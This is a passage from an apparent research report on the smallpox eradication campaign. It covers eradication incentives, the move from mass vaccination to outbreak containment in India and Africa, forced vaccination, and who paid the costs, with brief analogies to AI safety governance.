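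India would also have gained most of its benefit whatever other countries did, because most of that benefit was Indians not catching smallpox from each other. In terms of the four games, India should have acted alone. Barrett points out that India and many other poor countries tried to do so, but failed because they lacked the technical and managerial expertise. On this view, poor countries needed practical help as well as assurance about their neighbours. Barrett reaches a similar conclusion in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*.

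East Pakistan's first campaign supports this diagnosis. Between 1961 and 1966 its vaccinators reported 140 million vaccinations, more than twice the population. The total was exaggerated, and vaccinators repeatedly vaccinated people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, while missing others altogether. Reported cases fell to 69 in 1964 but rose to 6,648 in 1967. The government presumably wanted to be rid of smallpox, since it paid for so many vaccinations, but it had no way to check whom the vaccinators had reached.

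Still, a government may not want a policy very much even when its country would gain from it. A case study from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2025) describes the strain on India in those years. Droughts cut farm production by more than 16 percent, the government devalued the rupee by 57 percent in 1966, and inflation passed 20 percent in the early 1970s. Millions of refugees arrived from East Pakistan, and India fought a war with Pakistan in December 1971. The US$17 million had to come out of budgets in these years, while most of the gain was in prevented deaths, which no finance ministry could count as revenue.

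WHO's historians also give a less forgiving explanation than Barrett's. They write that after voting for eradication, countries were slow to take effective action, often because of inertia and only sometimes for lack of resources. Campaign staff frequently had to appeal to national leaders for adequate budgets. Inertia is hard to classify as either a lack of capacity or a lack of motive. Barrett's figures show that India was not in a prisoner's dilemma, but they cannot show that smallpox was a high priority for its government.

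### Where smallpox was mild

South Africa had the capacity to stop smallpox but little motivation to do so. It had a large industrial base, more than 10,000 health units that regularly saw patients, and a well-equipped virus laboratory. Its smallpox was an especially mild form of variola minor, about as severe as chickenpox. Between 1967 and 1972 it reported 502 cases and one death. Smallpox eradication therefore "held little interest" for the country, according to WHO's historians, and provincial officials spent little time on outbreaks.

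Embarrassment changed this. In December 1969 a report by WHO's director-general named South Africa and Ethiopia as the only endemic countries in Africa that had not yet started eradication programmes. South African health officials were angry and thought the report unfair, partly because it did not distinguish between mild and severe smallpox. But they also expected criticism from the independent African states, many of which were getting rid of the disease. In June 1970 they began an intensive vaccination campaign in the northern Transvaal, and the last known endemic case began in May 1971. The elimination of smallpox elsewhere increased South Africa's incentive to finish, because the country now stood out, whereas in the model's last-country problem it reduces that incentive.

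South Africa's officials may also have misjudged what was possible, and a government that believes elimination is impossible has no reason to pay for it, however large the benefit would be. In a letter to WHO in February 1970, the director of medical services claimed that people with no visible illness could carry the virus in their tonsils and infect others. He concluded that even vaccinating more than 80 percent of a population would not protect it, and he thought ending transmission completely was unrealistic. Donald Henderson replied that in Brazil, which had the same mild form of smallpox, only patients with a rash passed it on.

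Ethiopia lacked both the motive and the capacity to stop smallpox. It had few roads and fewer than 400 physicians for 25 million people. Its smallpox was variola minor, the milder form, and its health ministry at first denied that the country had the disease. The ministry was using most of its resources against malaria, a reasonable priority given that it had to choose. Even after Ethiopia's smallpox campaign began in 1970, its staff gave little priority to the Somali-speaking nomads of the Ogaden until 1976, partly because smallpox had not become established again in Somalia despite low immunity there. An epidemic followed in Somalia in 1977.

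Barrett's conclusion therefore fits the countries with severe smallpox, such as India and Bangladesh, better than those with the mild form. A mild disease reduces B, the last country's own yearly saving, but has little effect on the cost of elimination. South Africa and Ethiopia come closest among the endemic countries to Barrett's last country, which has too little to gain from elimination even though the rest of the world badly needs it. Both eventually eliminated smallpox, but in each case a neighbour suffered from the delay.

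### What changes in a less tidy world

The model in *Global Disease Eradication* assumes that all countries are identical, with the same R0, and that people within each country mix evenly. Because the countries are identical, the model has no equilibrium in which only some of them eliminate a disease. Yet in 1967 the rich countries had eliminated smallpox and many poorer ones had not. Inequality makes it easier to fund elimination in a poor country, because a rich country that expects to save a great deal can pay for it. But each potential donor may wait for another to pay.

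The assumption that people mix evenly is even weaker. Somalia went some 14 years without sustained transmission although few of its nomads were immune, and WHO's historians see no reasonable explanation except that susceptible people lived too far apart. A 1970 survey in Swaziland found vaccination scars on 51 percent of people under 15 and 20 percent of older people, yet the country had probably been free of smallpox since 1966. In such places R0 must have been well below 5. But scattered populations sometimes crowd together. The drought of 1974–75 drove an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people out of the Ethiopian Ogaden, many of them into refugee camps in Somalia and what is now Djibouti. Seasonal work on banana and sugar plantations also brought nomads together. This crowding probably helps to explain why sustained transmission returned to Somalia.

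Uneven mixing also affects the choices of individuals, who face a version of the last-country problem. As vaccination spreads, the risk of infection falls towards zero while the small risk from the vaccine stays the same, so self-interested people eventually decline it. In models with even mixing, voluntary vaccination therefore stops short of the threshold. Perisic and Bauch asked how smallpox could have disappeared even though vaccination was voluntary in many places.

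In the simulation, each of 5,000 people has a limited number of close contacts. Every day, each unvaccinated person compares the danger from infected contacts with the danger from the vaccine. At the starting values, a person with one infected contact has a 2 percent chance of catching the disease that day and, if infected, a 30 percent chance of dying, for a combined 0.6 percent risk of death. People believe the vaccine kills 0.1 percent of those who take it, a rate deliberately set higher than the real one. The person therefore chooses vaccination, as do the patient's other contacts, and the virus has almost no one left to infect.

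The result changes if people have many more contacts, each less likely to infect them. With ten times as many contacts and a tenth of the risk from each, one infected contact means a daily chance of death of only about 0.06 percent, less than the supposed risk from the vaccine, so people delay vaccination. Above a certain number of contacts, the infection spreads across the whole population, even though the average risk of infection is the same as before. Perisic and Bauch got similar results when they used settings specific to smallpox. They consider measles, which can hang in the air for long periods, closer to the case with many contacts. Smallpox usually needed prolonged face-to-face contact, so the people in most danger could generally see who was ill and had good reason to accept vaccination where it would do the most to stop the disease. This pattern of spread also meant that health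 workers could end transmission long before they had vaccinated everyone.

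## How the campaign moved from mass vaccination to containing outbreaks

Mass vaccination largely explains why smallpox ended in much of Africa and South America. But in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, smallpox kept spreading even though more than three-quarters of people were already fully or partly immune in 1967. It stopped there only when health workers learned to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it.

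### The 80 percent target

Before 1967, WHO's strategy relied entirely on mass vaccination. Until 1964, officials assumed that successfully vaccinating 80 percent of a population within four or five years would stop transmission. That figure matches the immunity threshold for an R0 of 5, but officials did not calculate it that way. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* calls it "an arbitrary figure with no scientific basis".

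In 1964 a WHO expert committee raised the vaccination target to 100 percent, because smallpox persisted in parts of India where reported vaccinations equalled 80 percent or more of the population. The committee ignored field studies from India showing that weak vaccine and repeated vaccination of the same people had left far fewer protected. Reported totals were also misleading in parts of western Nigeria, where they equalled 80 percent of the population but surveys found vaccination scars on fewer than 40 percent of people. WHO's handbook for the Intensified Programme returned the target to 80 percent, this time only because a well-run campaign could reasonably achieve it.

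Some places still had outbreaks even though most people there had vaccination scars. Matlab, in Bangladesh, was one, and CDC described another in a field investigation titled "Smallpox in a Well-Vaccinated Area of Niger". Judging programmes by vaccination also gave health workers a reason to hide cases. Supervisors in India treated a case of smallpox as evidence that the vaccinators had done a poor job, so health units suppressed reports.

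### Foege in eastern Nigeria

In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor, was preparing for a mass vaccination campaign in eastern Nigeria when smallpox broke out in the Ogoja area. He had little vaccine. He asked missionaries there, who had two-way radios, to find out which villages had cases. His team vaccinated people in those villages first, then used the remaining vaccine where the virus seemed most likely to spread. The outbreak ended within weeks. In *House on Fire*, Foege (2011) compares the strategy to firefighting, in which people pour water on the burning house and not on its neighbours.

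Surveillance and containment meant finding each outbreak quickly, isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them. English health officials had long controlled outbreaks in a similar way. Henderson and Klepac (2013) point out in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that the plan before the World Health Assembly in 1966 already combined this strategy with mass vaccination. But WHO's handbook advised countries with more than 5 reported cases per 100,000 people to investigate only major outbreaks and those in areas where mass vaccination was complete at first.

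In most endemic countries, conditions for containing outbreaks were better than WHO staff had expected. They had thought that few people would be immune, that cases would be scattered everywhere, and that there would be too few health posts to report them. But at least half the population usually had vaccination scars, cases clustered in fairly small areas, and even very poor countries had many health posts. Foege's team had shown that containment could start straight away.

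Mass vaccination may also have helped in eastern Nigeria. CDC staff believe they eliminated smallpox from its last stronghold in the region by vaccinating intensively in the city of Enugu before the Biafran war, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Nigeria and West Africa*.

### Results in western and central Africa

The regional campaign covered 21 countries with about 111 million people. At first, it relied mainly on gathering villagers at collection points and vaccinating them with jet injectors, according to *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*. *Lessons and Benefits* reports that 17 of the 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years.

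That figure makes the campaign look somewhat better than it was. *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of WHO's official history, shows that seven of the 21 countries had reported no cases in 1966, before the campaign began. Mobile teams had already vaccinated widely in many former French colonies, and Côte d'Ivoire stopped transmission in 1966. Still, several of the remaining countries had some of the highest smallpox rates in the world.

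It is also unclear how much containment contributed to the success. Foege and his colleagues began introducing it across the region only in the summer of 1968, about a year and a half after mass vaccination began. Reported cases fell from about 11,100 in 1967 to 5,400 in 1968 and 472 in 1969. The steep fall in 1969 suggests that containment helped, but northern Nigeria, the most heavily infected area, eliminated smallpox without adopting it. Its emirs could compel people to accept vaccination, as Indiana University Libraries note, while chiefs in western Nigeria had much less influence.

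### How surveillance and containment worked

The work began with setting up a reporting network, in which every health unit was supposed to send in a weekly list of smallpox cases, or a report of "nil" if it had seen none. Large undiscovered epidemics were most common in the areas of units that failed to report, although many officials assumed that these units had no smallpox. A good network took at least one or two years to build.

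When a report of smallpox came in, a small team went to the village and searched for more cases. In Brazil, each reported case led investigators to about 50 others. Teams carried a photograph of a child with smallpox and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. In Indonesia, they found that schoolchildren were excellent informants. Henderson and Klepac say children between 8 and 12 know almost everything that happens in their village and are happy to talk about it. Markets were also useful, because two searchers could question 300 to 500 visitors in a day and hear about villages 10 to 20 kilometres away.

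The team then isolated the patients, preferably at home, because hospitals could do little for them and often let visitors come and go. Campaign staff called some hospitals "smallpox transmission hospitals". The team then vaccinated the patient's household, other contacts and people living nearby. In the early years, teams usually vaccinated during the day and missed people who were out at work. In Africa and South America, this was still usually enough to end an outbreak, although a few more rounds of infection might occur first.

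Finally, the team looked for the source. Each patient must have caught the virus from someone else, who might belong to an outbreak nobody had found. Many investigators simply wrote "sporadic" on the form. *The Intensified Programme* explains why this was a mistake. If about two weeks pass between one case and the next, a single chain of infection produces at least 25 to 50 cases in a year. A country with 500 cases a year therefore has no more than 10 to 20 chains, and investigators can trace each one back.

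Rewards for reporting smallpox uncovered cases that the teams had missed. Indonesia first offered one in 1972. Indian officials worried that people would then expect money for reporting every other disease, but this did not happen. However, health workers kept quiet about the reward so that they could claim it themselves. The campaign solved this by paying two rewards, one to the person who reported the case and one to the health worker who investigated it. The public reported 48 percent of the outbreaks found in Somalia in 1977, where young nomads searched widely for cases to earn the money. In India the public reported only 8 percent in 1974 and 1975, and house-to-house searches found 62 percent, according to *The Intensified Programme*.

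### Why smallpox could be contained

Smallpox was unusually well suited to outbreak containment because only people with a rash could infect others. A team that found everyone with a rash had therefore found every source of infection.

The disease also spread slowly. Patients usually infected very few people, and most of those at risk were relatives and friends whom a team could list by name. The gap of about two weeks between cases gave the team time to reach them, although vaccination could not protect people who were already late in the incubation period.

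In most countries smallpox became much rarer for part of each year. Few villages were infected during that season, and teams that stopped an outbreak then could prevent many cases a few months later.

### India's searches

By September 1973, mass vaccination and fairly simple containment had eliminated smallpox from all but five countries. But they were not working in northern India, because the population was dense, health units hid cases, and infected people often travelled long distances. In 1974 and 1975, 18 percent of the Indian outbreaks that investigators traced had come from outside the state, compared with only 2 percent from outside the region in Ethiopia.

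Indian and WHO staff decided to stop waiting for reports of cases. Beginning in the autumn of 1973, general health workers in the worst-affected states set aside their usual duties for about a week at a time to look for smallpox in every village. According to *India and the Himalayan Area*, health units in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two large northern states, had reported 488 cases in the week before the October search, and the searchers found 9,815.

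Even so, the searchers missed many villages. Supervisors reported that they had covered 90 percent, but independent teams found that they had covered less than half. The campaign then had separate teams check a sample of places after every search and repeated the search wherever workers had missed more than 15 percent. It also stopped asking searchers to contain the outbreaks they found, because the extra work gave them a reason not to find any.

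These searches eventually covered all of India, house by house. University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic* reports that they reached 575,721 villages and 2,641 cities and involved more than 130,000 workers. Each national search used about eight tonnes of paper forms.

### The epidemic of 1974

Early in 1974 the programme seemed to be succeeding, but then smallpox spread explosively in Bihar, which reported 35,626 cases in May alone. Airline and railway workers went on strike, petrol prices doubled, and drought and then floods drove people from their homes. Migrant workers carried the virus from Jamshedpur, a steel city in southern Bihar, to 11 other states and Nepal, where it caused 300 outbreaks and at least 2,000 cases. India reported 188,003 cases that year, though the total was high partly because searchers found cases that health units would once have missed.

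The epidemic nearly ended the new strategy of containing outbreaks. India's director-general of health services still favoured mass vaccination, and he advised Bihar's health minister to withdraw staff from infected areas and vaccinate people in areas still free of smallpox. The minister had begun to do so when M. I. D. Sharma, who ran the smallpox programme, flew in with the national health minister and persuaded him to stop. At a meeting in June, the state minister proposed mass vaccination again. An Indian doctor remarked that when a house caught fire in the village where he grew up, people put water on that house and not on all the others. The minister allowed containment to continue for one more month.

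The critics had some reason to doubt containment, because it was not working in Bihar. Teams vaccinated people in only the 20 to 30 houses nearest to a patient, and many residents were out, hid from the vaccinators or kept visiting sick relatives. Staff did not have time to reach most outbreaks.

### Standards for every outbreak

In August 1974 the programme set three standards by which supervisors could judge the work in any area:

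- Teams should find at least 75 percent of outbreaks within 14 days of the first case.
- No new case should appear more than 17 days after a team found the outbreak. This allowed several days to vaccinate contacts and up to 12 more for immunity to develop.
- Investigators should identify the source of 90 percent of outbreaks.

India never met the first standard. In 1974 and 1975 its teams found 57 percent of outbreaks within 14 days. They started work on the day of discovery in 60 percent of outbreaks, and more than two days later in fewer than 10 percent. The share of outbreaks with cases appearing more than 20 days after containment began fell from 25–30 percent in 1974 to 5 percent in 1975. The standards were useful even when teams missed them, because a senior epidemiologist then had to find out what had gone wrong.

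Containment became far stricter over the following months. A team leader listed everyone in the 500 houses around a rural patient and sent vaccinators back until they had vaccinated everyone on the list. Four guards, working in pairs, watched each infected house day and night and vaccinated anyone who insisted on visiting. They received their pay only at the end, and all four lost their jobs and pay if a supervisor ever found the house unguarded. From January 1975, teams of 15 to 20 or more people had to vaccinate an infected village within two or three days, and others searched every house within 16 kilometres. One such operation cost about US$2,700.

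The campaign also tried to make isolation bearable. Guards brought food, water and firewood to patients' homes. Beggars could not afford to stay indoors, so Stephen Jones, an American epidemiologist, rented a house for an infected family and sent WHO a bill for 1,800 rupees. His superiors had already rejected the idea because they feared having to support beggars everywhere, and two of them planned to pay the bill themselves. WHO later accepted the practice, and hundreds of beggar families received food and lodging.

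At the end of June 1974, India had 6,401 outbreaks on its list, and each stayed there for at least four weeks after its last case. The number fell to 2,124 by the end of September and 285 by the end of December. Smallpox normally declined during the summer monsoon, so the season probably explains part of the fall, but it cannot explain why the number kept falling through the following winter and spring, when smallpox usually spread fastest. India's last patient, Saiban Bibi, was a homeless woman who had caught the disease in Bangladesh. She fell ill in May 1975 while begging at a railway station in Assam and infected nobody else.

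### Forced vaccination

A mass campaign can succeed even if some people refuse the vaccine, but in containment a single unvaccinated contact may keep the outbreak going. Teams were therefore under pressure to vaccinate particular people at once, with or without their consent. In *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance* (1995), the historian Paul Greenough drew on accounts by American epidemiologists who had worked in India and Bangladesh. The epidemiologists described teams that broke into homes at night, pulled people out of hiding and vaccinated them by force. Greenough argued that these methods could leave resentment that would harm later vaccination campaigns.

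WHO's own history also includes a May 1975 report from a supervisor in Bihar, who said his team had "climbed over the compound walls and forcibly inoculated each family member" in one house. The family then hid a mother who returned to the village with her baby, and the baby developed smallpox. The family had resisted from the start, so force may not have been why they hid the two, but it clearly did not win their cooperation. The India Forum's *Can India Beat Corona the Way It Beat Smallpox?* (2020) makes the broader criticism that the campaign took place in a destitute society that treated some lives as more expendable than others.

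Veterans of the campaign have generally described force as an exception. In their fullest account, the official history of 1988, which predates Greenough's article, Donald Henderson and other leaders of the campaign conceded that legal penalties for refusing vaccination usually achieved little and that forcing patients into hospital led families to hide them. But they defended other kinds of coercion as sometimes necessary. Refugee camps withheld food from people until they had been vaccinated, police stood by while teams worked, and Botswana threatened to expel a religious group that refused the vaccine. David Sencer, who directed CDC during the campaign, used his foreword to Foege's book to credit the hundreds of millions of Indians who accepted vaccination and helped to report cases.

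Both accounts may be true, since most people could have cooperated while teams used force on a minority. There seems to be no count of forced vaccinations, so it is hard to say how large that minority was or whether the campaign would have failed without force. The campaign could also get cooperation by using food, rewards and guards, but these took time and money, and teams trying to stop an outbreak were often short of both.

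### What had to be universal

Some people argue that containment worked only because earlier mass vaccination had made it possible. The threshold formula shows why this is plausible. Suppose that a share p of the population is already immune and that containment prevents a share c of the remaining infections. Each patient then infects on average

R = (1 − p) × (1 − c) × R0

people. If R0 is 5 and nobody is immune, containment must prevent more than 80 percent of infections to bring R below 1. If 75 percent of people are immune, each patient infects 1.25 others without containment, and preventing just over 20 percent of infections is enough. On these figures, even fairly careless containment would work in a well-vaccinated country, which may be why it so often did.

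In some places mass vaccination was enough by itself. Henderson and Klepac report that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before these countries could set up surveillance and containment. They rank heat-stable vaccine and the bifurcated needle as even more critical than surveillance and containment. WHO's historians judge that mass vaccination alone eliminated the disease, or would have, in South America and most of Africa, but not in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan. Eradication required success in those four countries too, so it could not have been achieved without containment.

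In 1972 WHO's smallpox staff proposed stopping mass vaccination and putting all resources into surveillance and containment. They knew this was too extreme, but thought national officials would not change their methods otherwise. The proposal also persuaded some of their own colleagues. By 1977 some WHO advisers in Somalia considered any mass vaccination heretical, whatever the local need.

The share of people who needed the vaccine differed from place to place, but every country needed to detect cases. Even where mass vaccination had stopped transmission, officials needed surveillance to know that it had. *Smallpox eradication*, a 1977 paper published by the Royal Society, puts the most emphasis on the campaign's need for an effective system for reporting cases, because the goal was to have none. Every country therefore had to be able to find an outbreak and respond to it, while many people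 could safely remain unvaccinated. If AI safety is similar, it may be more important for each frontier developer to be able to detect a dangerous failure quickly and stop it from spreading than for all of them to use the same safety measure.

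## Who paid for eradication

The campaign cost about US$298 million between 1967 and 1979, or US$23 million a year. The countries where smallpox was endemic paid about two-thirds of this. WHO and foreign donors paid the rest, often late and in amounts that barely kept the work going, although smallpox was costing the world more than US$1.3 billion a year.

### The accounts

*Lessons and Benefits* divides the spending like this:

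| Source | US$ million, 1967–1979 |
|---|---|
| Endemic countries (estimate) | 200 |
| WHO's Voluntary Fund | 37.6 |
| WHO's regular budget | 33.6 |
| Bilateral aid | 24.3 |
| Other United Nations bodies | 2.5 |

WHO's regular budget comes from dues that every member state must pay. The Voluntary Fund held donations made through WHO, and bilateral aid went directly from one government to another.

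The US$200 million is the least certain figure. WHO's historians estimated it from financial data for Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and patchier data from elsewhere. It is also unclear how much of it was extra spending. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson as arguing that most endemic countries spent little more on eradicating smallpox than they had already been spending to control it.

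A rough calculation supports him. *Lessons and Benefits* estimates that developing countries vaccinated about a fifth of their people each year, at 10 US cents per vaccination. For the 1.08 billion people in endemic countries, that comes to about US$22 million a year. Those countries spent an average of only about US$15 million a year during the campaign, so much of that money probably paid for work they would have done anyway.

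In 1966 WHO forecast a total cost of US$180 million, with US$48.5 million from international sources. The planners multiplied 1.79 billion vaccinations by 10 cents and assumed that international sources would pay about 30 percent. They made no allowance for inflation and had little reliable information about where smallpox was. International spending was twice the forecast.

### The vote of 1966

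WHO's director-general expected the industrialised countries, which paid most of WHO's costs, to object to a large smallpox budget. He therefore split his 1967 budget proposal in two, letting delegates consider US$2.4 million for smallpox separately from everything else, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, another chapter of the official history. If they refused it, they would show that they were less committed to eradication than their earlier resolutions implied.

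The extra dues were small for the countries that objected. The United States would pay about US$802,000 more, and its officials thought routine vaccination cost the country US$20 million a year. Britain would pay US$165,000 more, and it had recently spent US$3.8 million controlling imported outbreaks. But with the smallpox money included, WHO's budget would grow by almost 16 percent in a year. The French delegate, E. J. Aujaleu, argued that the budget should grow no faster than the economies of its main contributors. American policy was that WHO should give technical advice and leave supplies and equipment to other agencies, bilateral aid and voluntary gifts.

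France and the United States each proposed a smaller budget, and the Assembly's budget committee voted on all three:

| Proposal | Total budget (US$ million) | For smallpox (US$ million) | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50.0 | about 1 | 18 | 66 | 17 | 56 |
| United States | 50.4 | 1.4 | 36 | 54 | 7 | 60 |
| Director-general | 51.5 | 2.4 | 60 | 26 | 12 | 58 |

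The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication, supported the French plan. The director-general's plan had 34 more supporters than opponents, but a budget needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It passed with two votes to spare, the narrowest margin by which any WHO budget had ever passed.

Countries that had opposed the WHO budget still had to pay their share of it. Each country had one vote, though the five largest contributors paid roughly two-thirds of the dues and another 52 countries paid the minimum, about US$21,000 each. Because dues were compulsory, rich countries could not wait for each other to pay this part of the cost. To raise money for AI safety in the same way, governments would need an organisation whose members had already agreed to pay what a majority decided.

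The US$2.4 million was meant to support programmes in 41 countries, less than US$60,000 for each. Even then, some senior WHO staff had doubts, and in July 1966 they cut the smallpox unit's travel budget from US$6,400 to US$2,400, enough for about three trips, and its consultants' time from 23 months to three. They restored the money after Henderson, who was due to become the unit's chief, offered to withdraw.

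### The donors

WHO had to raise the rest of the international money from gifts, which eventually came to US$67 million. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* lists the contributors, of which these were the largest:

| Donor | US$ million | Main form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0 | Aid to western and central Africa, later cash for Ethiopia |
| Sweden | 15.7 | Cash for India and Bangladesh |
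| Soviet Union | 8.8 | Vaccine |
| Netherlands | 2.8 | Cash |
| Canada | 2.5 | Cash and goods |
| Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation | 1.8 | Cash |
| Denmark | 1.1 | Cash |
| United Kingdom | 1.0 | Cash |
| Norway | 1.0 | Cash |

These figures leave out dues. The United States owed about a third of the extra dues for smallpox in 1967. If it paid the same share throughout, it contributed another US$11 million in dues.

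The Soviet figure is probably much too low. The Soviet Union donated more than 1,400 million doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, mainly to Asian countries, while the United States donated more than 190 million, mainly to western and central Africa. Donors set the value of their own vaccine, most of them at US$10 to US$16 per thousand doses, but production in an industrialised country cost US$30 to US$40 per thousand. At that cost, the Soviet vaccine would have been worth US$42 million to US$56 million, roughly twice the American total in the table. However, some of it arrived before 1967, and Soviet laboratories may have had lower costs.

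Cash was much scarcer than vaccine. According to Henderson, whom Barrett quotes in *Global Disease Eradication*, all donors together gave less than US$200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. After searches in late 1973 found far more smallpox in India than expected, WHO appealed for help. Sweden gave more than US$9 million for India between 1974 and 1976, and Sweden, Norway and Denmark together gave more than US$5 million for Bangladesh. Gifts through WHO rose from US$1.3 million in 1973 to US$10.5 million in 1975.

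The Nordic governments had already set this money aside as aid to India and Bangladesh, so they were choosing to spend it on smallpox eradication rather than on other good uses in those two countries. That may have been easier than finding new money for a benefit shared by the whole world.

### Petrol, repairs and a cash reserve

Most donations were for a particular country or consisted of particular goods, so small amounts of cash that WHO could spend on anything were especially useful. In western and central Africa, governments paid their own staff and the United States provided almost everything else, except petrol and vehicle repairs. WHO paid for these from its regular budget, and the comparatively small sums allowed the governments to run eradication programmes.

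The smallpox unit got a cash reserve almost by accident. Many countries were slow to start in 1967, partly because vehicles took 12 to 18 months to arrive. WHO's South-East Asia region spent only about US$295,000 of the US$815,000 it had for smallpox. The region's director released the rest, and WHO used some of it to buy bifurcated needles and jet injectors that the unit could send wherever countries needed them.

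The African region kept its unspent money until the end of the year and then had to return it to headquarters. WHO's finance division used it to cover bills that the smallpox unit had already paid from donations. This gave the unit back some donated cash, which, unlike the regular budget, it could carry over to the next year as a reserve for emergencies. The unit topped up the reserve in much the same way almost every year.

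By 1969 most countries had started their programmes, and WHO's smallpox unit was short of money. WHO found it hard to move funds to where smallpox was. At the end of 1970 the Americas had US$569,000 a year for smallpox but could use at most US$300,000, because Brazil had nearly eliminated the disease. The regional director agreed with these figures but didn't want his total budget cut, because he needed more for malaria. WHO's director-general left the regional shares unchanged, and from 1972 he stopped requiring the regions to spend a minimum amount on smallpox.

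### The shortfalls of 1975 and 1976

Campaign staff had hoped that money would come more easily once donors could see that eradication was possible. In November 1974 WHO appealed for another US$3.3 million, and by early January it had received US$2.1 million. Henderson then learned from WHO's printed budget proposal that it planned to cut its own smallpox allocations by 29 percent. Members of WHO's Executive Board asked about the cut but did not reverse it.

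In July 1975 the unit was short of the money it needed beyond the regular budget. It had about US$1.4 million of the US$2 million it needed for 1975, and only US$345,000 of the US$1.56 million it needed for 1976.

By February 1976 Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox. Henderson warned that its programme would run out of money in April or May, and Bangladesh's at the end of March. He feared undiscovered outbreaks in Sudan and Somalia and agreed that they needed an epidemiologist, but worried about how to pay for one. The US government's aid agency gave US$3 million for Ethiopia in 1976 and 1977. One more epidemiologist might not have prevented the Somali epidemic of 1977, but would have cost far less than the US$2.2 million that WHO spent in Somalia that year.

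### What the world got back

Smallpox cost the world an estimated US$1.35 billion a year. Developing countries lost at least US$1 billion in 1967, nearly all of it the future output of people who died. Industrialised countries spent about US$350 million, mostly on keeping smallpox out. Both figures are rough, because WHO's historians extrapolated the first mainly from research in India, and the second from a single American study and an assumed cost of 25 cents per person in other rich countries.

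Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, compares the value today of saving US$1.35 billion a year for ever, at a discount rate of 3 percent, with a cost of about US$100 million. In millions of dollars, that gives

1,350 / 0.03 = 45,000

45,000 / 100 = 450.

Every dollar spent on eradication therefore brought benefits worth about US$450. Barrett counts only the international money, which he treats as the extra cost of eradicating smallpox rather than controlling it. Including the endemic countries' US$200 million lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. The higher figure is more accurate if Henderson was right that these countries spent little more than usual.

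A year earlier, in *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett had put the ratio at about 90 to 1. He did not show the calculation there, but a discount rate of 5 percent and a cost of US$298 million give almost exactly that result. Leaving out the lost output of people who died reduces the yearly saving to about US$420 million, as the table also shows.

| Yearly saving (US$ million) | Discount rate | Cost (US$ million) | Benefit per dollar |
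|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 3% | 100 | 450 |
| 1,350 | 3% | 298 | 151 |
| 1,350 | 5% | 298 | 91 |
| 420 | 3% | 298 | 47 |
| 420 | 5% | 298 | 28 |

All these ratios are probably somewhat too high. They assume that smallpox would have continued to cost as much every year as it did in 1967, but the disease was already declining, from 59 endemic countries and territories in 1959 to 31 by early 1967. They also count the full savings from the start, although countries could not safely stop vaccinating until much later. At a 3 percent discount rate, a 13-year delay reduces the value of the savings by about a third. Eradication would still have been an excellent investment if the true ratio were a tenth of any of these.

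### Why money stayed short

The United States spent US$150 million a year on keeping smallpox out. At a 3 percent discount rate, ending that expense was worth US$5 billion, 50 times the total international spending on eradication. Barrett concludes that the United States would have gained even if it had covered all of that spending itself.

*Lessons and Benefits* cites an estimate that the United States recovers all its contributions every 26 days, and Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* repeats it. At savings of US$150 million a year, however, 26 days would recover only about US$11 million. Recovering the US$25 million in gifts would take two months, which is still quick. The 26-day estimate may assume a higher yearly saving.

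Barrett suggests two reasons why the money was still hard to raise. One is free riding. The United States may have hoped that others would pay, and may have thought this fair because they would benefit too.

As pure self-interest, this would have been a poor gamble. Suppose that eradication is worth US$5 billion to a country and the bill is US$100 million. If the country waits, it saves US$100 million if others pay but loses US$5 billion if nobody does. If q is the probability that others will pay, waiting is better only if

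q × 5,000 > 5,000 − 100,

which means that q must be above 98 percent. Even if others did pay eventually, a single year's delay would cost the United States US$150 million, more than the whole bill.

American officials did not have these figures in 1966. They thought vaccination cost US$20 million a year, so ending it was worth about US$670 million at the same discount rate. That was still nearly 14 times the forecast international bill of US$48.5 million, so paying the whole bill made sense if eradication had even an 8 percent chance of success. The United States could still have held back out of a sense of fairness, but its stated objection in 1966 was to WHO paying for supplies, and it spent US$17 million on its own bilateral aid.

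Barrett's other reason is that the gains were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied for them. The American figures fit this well. Of the US$150 million, US$93 million was the cost of giving vaccinations, US$42 million was the value of work missed because of vaccination and its side effects, and US$14.5 million was the cost of checking travellers and delaying ships. Millions of people and firms would each save a little, while the contribution had to come out of a government budget.

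WHO's historians add that prevention earns politicians little gratitude because nobody knows who would otherwise have fallen ill. They also found it hard to keep governments and agencies interested for much more than five or six years. International spending fell from US$7.5 million in 1969 to US$5 million in 1973, mainly because the American-backed programme in western and central Africa had succeeded and India was making more of its own vaccine. Spending then rose to more than US$13 million in 1975, so fading interest only partly explains the shortage.

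Many potential donors also doubted that eradication would work. The failed campaign against malaria had cost more than US$2 billion, according to Miller and colleagues. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, had supported that campaign and decided not to pay for another eradication campaign. It gave the smallpox campaign about US$428,000 up to 1972 and nothing afterwards. Doubt convincingly explains the shortage of donations in the early years, but much less so in early 1976, when only one country was known to have the disease.

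Simple inattention may have mattered more than Barrett's account allows. WHO had seldom asked governments for extra money except to fight malaria, and they were not used to giving it. WHO's historians reviewed the origin of each contribution and found that campaign staff had obtained every one by appealing to the donor personally, often several times. Such appeals would probably have little effect on a government that was deliberately leaving others to pay, but they could work well on one that had never given smallpox much thought.

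## How WHO coordinated countries it could not compel

WHO could not make any country start a smallpox campaign, follow a plan or pay for one. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980* describes WHO's only authority as "moral suasion". Its members voted for eradication in 1959, but its headquarters did very little for seven years. After 1967 a small international staff got dozens of governments to act, mostly by helping them and sometimes by embarrassing them.

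### The Soviet proposal

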